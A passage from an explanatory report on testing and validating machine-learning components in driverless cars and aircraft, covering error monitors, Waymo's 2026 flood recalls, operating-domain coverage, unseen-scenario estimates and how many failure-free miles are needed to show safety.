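Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among those the monitors accepted. The monitor that used the network's internal values was the most selective. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

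They also damaged the images artificially. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the monitor for unusual images caught nearly all of these errors, but only because it rejected 95% of the images. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught errors in only 6.0% of images. How much the monitor helps depends on whether the damage changes one of the four properties it measures.

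### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The monitor for unusual images reduced the error rate on undamaged images so little because unusual inputs are mostly not the ones the network gets wrong. The network gave a correct answer for 79% of the images the monitor rejected, and 80% of the network's errors were on images the monitor accepted.

A network can find the runway in an exceptionally bright image, even if the training data contained nothing as bright, because the runway may still have clear edges. It can fail on an ordinary image because the runway may be so small that a box a few pixels off no longer matches it. Whether an input is unusual depends on the training data, but whether the output is wrong also depends on the particular network. Retraining the network on the same images can therefore change which outputs are wrong without making any input more or less unusual.

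A better reason to reject unusual inputs is that test results do not apply to them. Engineers who have measured a 1% error rate on images taken in clear daylight have little idea of the rate in fog, which may be 2% or 60%. A monitor that rejects foggy images keeps the network within the conditions where the 1% was measured, even if the network would have handled most of those images correctly. Catching errors within those conditions is a separate task that needs a monitor tested against actual errors.

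### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

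The perception system had worked at least in part. The defect was that on faster roads the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it. Waymo's filing leaves the cause field blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether the planner rated the danger too low, rated a sudden stop as more dangerous, or followed some other rule.

That same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which all 3,791 affected cars were allowed to drive. It changed their maps and added weather-related restrictions for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a formal recall. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

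Restricting the domain was a sensible first response because Waymo could do it within hours, before it had written and tested new driving software. A car that stays parked during a flood warning cannot drive into a flood, even if its planner is faulty. The drawback was lost service, including a pause of several weeks in San Antonio.

The restriction failed a month later in Atlanta, where more than two inches of rain fell during rush hour on 20 May. Waymo's cars got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). An AJC videographer got stuck three times on one trip, and at one point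 her taxi drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo then suspended service in several cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and later resumed it (AJC, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026).

The cars were meant to avoid floods, but the restriction relied largely on flood predictions, so it gave no protection when the water arrived before the warning. AJC also asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather service predicts, and Waymo did not answer.

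Suppose a fleet would meet 100 flooded roads a year and drive into 10 of them. If warnings come in time for the cars to avoid 80, the fleet still meets 20 and drives into two. The restriction has cut dangerous events by 80%, but a car that meets a flood is as likely to drive in as before. Reducing that chance takes better flood detection or a better response to floods.

The same pattern recurred in San Francisco. On 18 November, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused the service (Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company stopped its cars across the Bay Area in advance because forecasters expected severe storms and the highest tides of the year (ABC News (2026), *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Restricting the domain works best against hazards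 like these, which cover a large area and can be forecast days ahead.

### Conditions that nobody listed

An ODD lists only the conditions its writers thought of, which is an obvious objection to relying on one. The objection is especially serious for learned components. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating conditions completely. Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, and an ODD written by the same team might well have omitted them too.

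Deriving the ODD from data can reveal combinations of speed and altitude that no expert would have written down, but somebody still chooses what to record. If the records omit water depth, the resulting domain cannot exclude deep water. Monitors for unusual inputs have a similar limitation, since they detect only differences in the properties they measure.

In San Antonio, however, the developers had evidently thought of floodwater, because the software could detect it, so a longer list of conditions would not have saved the car. A system can also fail to recognise familiar conditions. Another Waymo recall concerned cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they failed to recognise the zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

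The main reply to the objection is that a bounded domain makes claims testable. "This car has a serious failure less than once in 10,000 hours" has no definite meaning without a stated domain, because the rate in summer sunshine differs from the rate in a snowstorm. Once the maker has stated the domain, testers know which conditions to sample and what would count against the claim, and they can count how many conditions they have tried. If the imaginary robotaxi hits a cyclist on a lit city street in light rain, its maker cannot dismiss the crash as outside the ODD.

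This reply is only partly convincing, because after every failure the maker can redefine the domain to exclude the conditions in which it happened, leaving no failures on record inside the domain. A claim that a car is safe on all roads that are not flooded is of little use to a passenger if the car cannot stay off flooded roads. A safety claim therefore has to include how often the car crosses the domain's boundary, how often it detects the crossing, and what it does next.

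Suppose a robotaxi leaves its domain once every 1,000 hours and its monitors detect 95% of these exits. The monitors then miss one exit every 20,000 hours. If one in ten missed exits ends in a crash, they cause one crash every 200,000 hours. That is five times the limit for a maker that has promised no more than one crash in a million hours, even if the car never crashes inside its domain.

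## What does it mean to cover the operating domain with tests?

Engineers need a list of things to test, and a rule for when each one counts as tested, before they can claim that their tests cover an ODD like the imaginary robotaxi's. Coverage is the share of the list that the tests have exercised. A team can easily reach 100% with a short list, so the figure means little until somebody has examined the list.

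### From a sentence to a test

Engineers usually list scenarios, which are descriptions of sequences of events. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of detail for scenarios and illustrates them with a car following a truck round a motorway curve. In this version, the truck also brakes, and the numbers are invented.

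| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The truck brakes. |
| Logical scenario | Curve radius 500 to 1,500 m, lane width 3.5 to 3.75 m, speed of both vehicles 15 to 25 m/s, gap 20 to 60 m, truck's braking 2 to 6 m/s² |
| Concrete scenario | Curve radius 800 m, lane width 3.6 m, speed of both vehicles 22 m/s, gap 35 m, truck's braking 6 m/s² |

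A functional scenario describes a situation in words, which experts from different fields can discuss early in development. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. It can also include the probability of each value and conditions that link the quantities, for example that the truck must be ahead of the car. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, and testers can run only this kind. Testers also need criteria for passing and failing, which turn a scenario into a test case (*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020). Here the car might pass if it stays in its lane and does not touch the truck.

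Engineers can derive scenarios from rules or from recorded drives. One car manufacturer based its logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system on a UN regulation, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). For recorded drives, *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how analysts identify concrete scenarios in the recordings and assign each to a logical scenario, creating a new logical scenario if necessary.

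A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, since the gap can be 35 metres or 35.01. Testers therefore divide each range into classes and pick representative values, often including the limits. Menzel and colleagues point out that this produces tests systematically but does not determine how much coverage is meaningful.

### Ten attributes with five values each

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes and engineers divide each into five values, such as five levels of rain and five levels of light. The number of combinations is

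5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take more than 18 years.

Testers can settle for trying every pair of values instead. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test sets all ten attributes and so covers 45 pairs of values, which means that at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests are necessary.

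In fact, 25 tests are not quite enough. They could cover every pair only if no pair were repeated, so any two tests could share at most one value. Each value would also have to appear in five tests, to be paired with all five values of every other attribute. Any given test would then share each of its ten values with four other tests. Those would have to be 40 different tests, but there are only 24 others. By the same count, 25 tests can cover at most six attributes. Ten attributes need more tests, but still only a few dozen.

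Pairwise coverage guarantees that if two particular values always cause a failure together, whatever values the other eight attributes take, at least one test will trigger it. Three-way coverage extends the guarantee to failures that need a combination of three values. Ten attributes have 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of values, so covering all 15,000 triples takes at least 125 tests.

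A pairwise test set can miss most of those triples. Forty tests cover at most 40 × 120 = 4,800 of them, which leaves at least 68% untried. The vehicle safety specialist Koopman gives an example of why this matters in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a driverless car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding up a portable sign, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign round. A pairwise test set might contain a hand on a fixed stop sign, a hand on a portable "slow" sign, and a portable stop sign leaning against a fence. These tests would cover every pair in the road worker's case, but not a hand on a portable stop sign.

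### Counting cells in a collision-avoidance system

Some combinations of conditions cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, and engineers can save work by removing them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a method for this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close.

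Their method begins by grouping parameters. For example, engineers might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one attribute, after checking that this hides no difference that matters for safety. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so the researchers left them separate.

Next they analysed how the inputs depend on one another. Some dependencies follow from physics, and engineers can use them to rule out combinations of inputs. Others are statistical patterns in the data, which can make a combination rare but not impossible. Removing rare combinations weakens the claim of completeness, so the researchers would do it only with the certification authority's consent. For VerticalCAS, they used only physical dependencies.

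The researchers turned these dependencies into two constraints. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, while the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. They treat a vertical distance of 100 feet as the threshold for a near-collision. With *τ* seconds left until the aircraft are closest, the largest altitude difference that can still lead to one is

*h*(*τ*) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × *τ* / 60) feet.

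At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, so the researchers removed combinations with a larger difference. At about 26 seconds and above, the whole range up to 1,500 feet remains. The other constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

They then divided the range of each input into intervals. A cell is a combination of one interval from each input.

| Input | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals after simplification |
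|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The simplification kept the other aircraft level and ignored the previous advice. The two physical constraints then reduced the 192,000 cells to 76,416, a cut of 60.2%.

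Finally, the researchers counted how many cells their existing data covered. The 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations fell in only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). Of the 76,416 cells that remained under the constraints, the data covered 2,001 (2.62%). These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but they show that a large data set can still miss most of the cells.

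The program also lists the 74,415 empty cells, so engineers can see which conditions are untested. They can turn each cell into a new simulated encounter, run it and count again until none is empty. By contrast, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its final grid situations that never came up in testing, and acknowledges that this can leave out rare dangerous ones.

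Stefani and colleagues write that their constraints preserve every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on their assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, engineers would have to add the two speeds, as the researchers note. The limit at 10 seconds then rises from 633 to 1,167 feet, and some of the removed cells become dangerous again. Removing diverging encounters is harder to defend, because two aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the system does not tell one of them to turn back towards the other. Tests ought to check for that mistake.

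The much larger cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from leaving out two inputs. A system that gave bad advice only after a particular earlier instruction might pass a test in each of the 76,416 cells.

### What EASA asks for

Stefani and colleagues developed their method because EASA expects applicants to show that they have covered the ODD but does not prescribe how. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, the *Concept Paper*, EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the ODD. Representative data are independent samples that follow the right distribution, so that each condition appears in proportion to how common it is.

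To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes (cells with one dimension per parameter) and counting the data points in each. The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Applicants should also evaluate the trained model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

The guidance does not define the necessary level or specify how finely to divide each parameter, how many points each hypercube needs, or how closely the data must follow the right distribution. These choices greatly affect how much testing is needed. With ten parameters and five intervals each, covering all pairs takes a few dozen tests. With 100 intervals each, there are 450,000 pairs, and covering them takes at least 10,000 tests. EASA says that applicants must assess completeness case by case and most cases need extensive expert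 judgment.

Test coverage is especially difficult to achieve for images. EASA warns that measurable parameters such as altitude, time of day and brightness may be too shallow to describe them, because nobody can codify every possible background. A data set might cover every combination of altitude and brightness but contain no images of a runway beside a car park.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It opened them for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

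### Coverage and frequency

EASA's two properties can pull a test programme in different directions. Suppose 95% of the robotaxi's encounters with pedestrians take place in easy conditions, where it makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 encounters. The other 5% take place on rainy nights, where it makes one in every 100. Its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.06%.

A team that divides 1,000 tests equally between the two conditions will probably find the problem with rainy nights, since it can expect about five failures there. But if it pools all the results, it will report a failure rate of about 0.5%, more than eight times the true rate. A team that samples encounters as they occur in service will get the right overall rate on average, but it will run only about 50 tests on rainy nights and has a 60% chance of seeing no failures there.

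Testers can get the benefits of both approaches by testing each condition thoroughly and then weighting its failure rate by its share of real use. These shares form the operational profile, and errors in them directly affect the estimated overall failure rate. If the same robotaxi moves to a city where 15% of encounters happen on rainy nights, its overall failure rate rises to 0.16%.

The German team behind the VerticalCAS count examined the difference in a companion study. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the range of altitude differences into 100 bands, and their simulation data filled about 90% of them. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, however, whereas the target was a broad bell curve extending to 2,800 feet on either side. To measure the mismatch they used the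 Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the share that band *x* should have and *Q*(*x*) is its share in the data. A perfect match gives 0. The researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure, and the altitude data scored 1.04.

That verdict is open to question. An empty band would make *D* infinite, so the researchers gave each empty band a nominal share of one in a million, and the score depends partly on that choice. The same data scored as good on a different measure, Cramér's V. The target bell curve was also an expert's assumption. The researchers concede that realistic encounters cluster around small altitude differences, so the data may be closer to reality than the curve was.

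They had trouble with the chi-squared test too, although EASA names it as a possible method. The test rejected even the data on time to closest approach, which matched their target almost perfectly. For a given mismatch, the test statistic grows with the number of samples, so in a very large data set even a trivial mismatch becomes statistically significant. Suppose two conditions should each make up 50% of the data and one makes up 50.2%. With 10,000 samples the statistic is 0.16, far below the usual rejection threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million samples it is about 32, and the test rejects the data.

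### Failures inside a covered cell

In the VerticalCAS count, a single data point covers a cell, whether or not the system's advice was correct. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system that passes the test in a cell may still fail elsewhere in the same cell.

In the braking truck example, one cell might cover speeds of 20 to 25 m/s and gaps of 20 to 30 metres. Suppose the car reacts after one second and then brakes as hard as the truck. It hits the truck if the gap is shorter than the distance it travels in that second, which is 20 metres at 20 m/s and 25 metres at 25 m/s. The cell therefore contains both a test that passes, at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and one that ends in a collision, at 25 m/s with a gap of 20 metres.

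Collisions occur in a quarter of this cell. One randomly chosen test has a 75% chance of missing them, and ten have a 6% chance of all missing them. An engineer who knows the formula can do better by testing the highest speed with the smallest gap. But no such formula exists for a learned component. A detector might lose the truck only when low sun reflects off its rear doors at a certain angle, and an engineer couldn't tell from the description of the cell where to look.

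Tests are less likely to miss failures when the cells are smaller, but the number of cells quickly becomes too large to test. Halving every interval in a grid with ten attributes multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Testers can also use a program to search each cell for the point where the system performs worst.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test quality inside the network instead, using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. They modelled it on code coverage in conventional software. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating test sets designed to raise it. Test sets with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural images and pushed the networks towards certain answers.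 Activating a neuron is easy, and it does not show whether the network combines its neurons' outputs correctly.

### Estimating what the tests missed

A grid contains only combinations of attributes that somebody chose. For the rest, car makers use ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from how a driving function interacts with its surroundings. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023).

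The scenario behind Waymo's school-bus fault has been in several of these areas. After the August 2025 software update, a car waiting at a stop arm was in an unknown hazardous scenario. The scenario became known, but was still hazardous, when Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The November correction was supposed to make it known and safe, and NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry concerns whether it did.

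The main aim under the standard is to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Before release, the maker has to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". That seems to require knowledge of scenarios nobody has seen, but statistics offers a partial answer in the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as wartime codebreakers. If testers have recorded *N* encounters and *n*₁ scenario types appeared exactly once, then

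probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

If a test fleet records 10,000 encounters and 12 scenario types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. If we shuffled the 10,000 encounters, the last one would be of a type not found among the other 9,999 only if it belonged to one of those 12 types, and the chance of that is 12 in 10,000. The next real encounter should have almost the same chance of being new. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would then have about 120 a day of types that the testers had never recorded.

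The estimate is uncertain. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such types instead of 12, which would have given 0.08% or 0.16%. If no type had appeared exactly once, the estimate would have been zero, even though the true probability could still be above zero.

It also relies on the encounters being independent samples of future use. The figure does not apply if the fleet moves to another city or was tested only in summer. Encounters on the same day are also often related. One street parade might produce 50 encounters with people in costume, and the type would count as seen 50 times. Testers can reduce this problem by counting days instead of encounters. If 20 types appeared on only one of 200 test days, testers should expect about 20 / 200 = 0.1 new types on the next day, or one every ten days.

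A more awkward problem is that the estimate depends on how analysts define a type. It falls to zero if they put all 12 rare types under "pedestrian crosses the road", and rises to 100% if they describe every encounter so precisely that no two are alike. Analysts should therefore fix their definitions before they count, and distinguish types by differences that could change what the car ought to do. They also have to notice when an encounter is new, which is hard if they rely on recordings labelled by the same perception system that got the scene wrong.

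Even if the 0.12% estimate is correct, testers can't tell from it how dangerous the new types are or how many exist. There might be 60 unseen types, each with a one in 50,000 chance of appearing per encounter, or 12,000, each with a one in 10 million chance. Both add up to 0.12%. If the testers go on to 100,000 encounters, the chance of meeting a new type falls to about 0.02% with the 60 types but stays at almost 0.12% with the 12,000.

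### Many rare hazards

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) applies this kind of reasoning to hazards. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, repairs them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles, and the developer sees only 1% of them in the same distance. After repairing those 1,000 or so kinds, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

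Each of those 100,000 hazards is negligible on its own, but together they cause ten times as many surprises as a single hazard that occurs every 10 million miles, even though any developer would want to repair that one. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, because the rare events at the end of the distribution add up to a large share of the total.

If real hazards follow it, finding enough of the unknown ones may be economically infeasible, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough to release.

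Whether they do follow it is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. His example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to stop for any large object in its lane no longer needs separate repairs for sofas, ladders and fallen trees. If each of the 1,000 repairs removed 50 of the 100,000 kinds, without overlap, the car would meet a surprise every 2 million miles instead of every 1.01 million. Koopman accepts part of this point in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he writes that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

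Koopman is nevertheless more pessimistic in his more recent essay. He expects the problem to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future, because the world keeps changing and retraining a network on a failure does not always fix it. He argues that robotaxi companies have in effect conceded this by relying on remote assistants for situations their cars cannot handle. These assistants also make mistakes, as in the school-bus case of January 2026.

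Developers can tell which of Koopman's two cases theirs resembles by applying the Good–Turing estimate only to the unsafe surprises. In both cases, a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 of them. With 100 kinds, almost every kind appears several times, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a known kind. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the estimate gives the next one a 99% chance of being new. The developer would then know that repairing the hazards one by one was hardly making the car safer, but not what the other 99,000 hazards were.

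## How much testing without failure would prove a system safe?

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to use it for a long time and count the failures. Makers of driverless cars cannot list every hazard in advance, but they can drive the cars on ordinary roads and record how many miles pass without a death. From that number they can calculate an upper limit on the death rate, even if they never identify the unlisted hazards.

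### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It completes one mile safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* miles in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers who have seen no failures in *n* miles can reject a given value of *p* with 95% confidence if a car that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

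(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. NHTSA (2026) puts the 2025 rate at nearly the same level, 1.10, which gives 272 million miles.

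The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. At 99% it rises to 422 million miles, and at 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to 64 million. The car safety standard ISO 21448 contains the same formula, but Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that it does not prescribe a confidence level. A maker can therefore cut the required distance by more than three-quarters just by choosing a lower confidence level.

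A car can also be safer than human drivers and still fail the test. A car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe as human drivers has a 74% chance, and a car would have to be almost 60 times as safe to have a 95% chance.

### Less severe events, and tests with failures

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers can put a limit on the injury rate with fewer miles. They can also allow for some failures. If they decide in advance to accept up to *k* failures, they find the number *m* for which

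e⁻ᵐ (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05

and drive *m*/*p* miles. The value of *m* is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one and 7.8 for three. The table gives the miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock give no rate for serious injuries, so the figure of 5 is an assumption.

| Event | Benchmark per 100 million miles | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
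|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 4.1 million |
| Any reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 6.2 million | 10 million |
| Serious injury | 5 (assumed) | 60 million | 95 million | 155 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million | 711 million |

Before starting, testers have to choose how many failures the test will allow. Suppose they plan for none, see one, and extend the test to the distance that allows one. A car exactly at the benchmark then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If they would also extend the test after a second failure, it rises to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as final. The maker has to start a new test from zero, after modifying the system if the failure was serious enough.

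The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which let testers decide as results come in whether to continue. They save effort when failures occur, but they rarely reduce the minimum amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's test needs less driving than the failure-free formula only if testers accept at least about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is better than required.

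### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

A test record with no deaths gives an upper limit on the death rate but not the rate itself. To estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, testers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. For a car as safe as human drivers, that takes 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

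Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still if the difference is small. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

*n* = λ (*z* / (*H* − λ))²,

where *H* is the human rate, λ is the car's rate and *z* depends on how sure testers want to be. With *z* = 1.645, the test has 95% confidence and the distance is 5 billion miles. But a car that really is 20% better would then pass only half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, *z* has to be 2.487, and the distance grows to 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the hundred cars. On average 99 people would die during the test. For a car that is only 5% better, the same calculation gives 215 billion miles.

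The human rate is not known exactly, and it changes over time, falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. These figures are calculated as if it were exact and constant, and allowing for the uncertainty would increase the miles required. Even for injuries, showing a 20% improvement with an 80% chance of success takes 161 million miles.

### Flight software and ten billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail in no more than one of 10⁹ ten-hour missions, or once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. At an average speed of 25 mph, there is about one death per 3.7 million hours of human driving on American roads, so the flight software has to be roughly 2,700 times as reliable per hour.

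If engineers test *N* copies at once and replace each one that fails, the expected time until they have seen *r* failures is

10¹⁰ × *r* / *N* hours.

Testing one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford more than ten. One failure is also too few to reliably distinguish software that meets the target from software ten times worse. To keep the risk of error small either way, Butler and Finelli would wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

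Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If testers start with no idea of the failure rate and a system runs for *t* hours without failure, it has about an even chance of running for another *t* hours failure-free. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 hours without failure, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing another million without one.

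### Why repairing the bugs does not help enough

Developers repair a program after each failure and continue testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to this trend. Developers extrapolate the formula to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. If this extrapolation worked for very low failure rates, they would not have to test the final version for 10¹⁰ hours.

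Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its chance of failing on each input fell in six stages from 98% to 0.08%. A straight line fits the logarithms of these figures fairly well, and on that line each bug is about four times as rare as the one before.

A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so to meet the target of one failure in 10⁹ missions, it may fail on no more than 10⁻⁹ / 360,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. According to the fitted line, programmers would reach that rate by removing 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure on about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs, so finding it would take an average of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between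 45,000 and 680,000 years.

On average, a bug that causes one failure per million hours takes a million hours of ordinary operation to find. To bring the total failure rate down to the target, programmers have to find bugs that cause failures almost as rarely as the target allows. In Butler and Finelli's main example, the growth model reduces the testing time only from 1.14 million years to 340,000 years.

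Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every repair works and that a trend fitted to six points continues for another 17 bugs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that even if a growth model predicted every earlier version well, the latest change could have made the system much worse, and the prediction would not reflect this until the next failure.

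Growth models are more useful for frequent events. The same researchers fitted eight of them to data on 528 occasions over 51 months when a Waymo test car handed control back to its driver. Most of the models' predictions were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic until the researchers corrected them using each model's past errors. After that, most of the models they compared gave roughly the same prediction, typically 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next handover. Waymo could check such a prediction within days.

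Developers can also look for bugs deliberately by testing difficult scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that this does not always reduce risk faster than ordinary driving. If a fault causes failures in a share *q* of real situations, ordinary driving finds it within *t* situations with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ. Chosen scenarios find it sooner only if they trigger it at a rate higher than *q*. They may also reveal faults that hardly matter in service. In large IBM systems, more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing any one of them made almost no difference.

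### If the assumptions are wrong

The failure-free formula is valid only if failures are independent, the test resembles real use, the software stays the same and testers recognise every failure.

Failures often come in clusters, for example because one storm affects many cars. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each failure has a probability λ of leading straight to another. The chance of *n* trials without failure is then

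(1 − *p*) (1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹.

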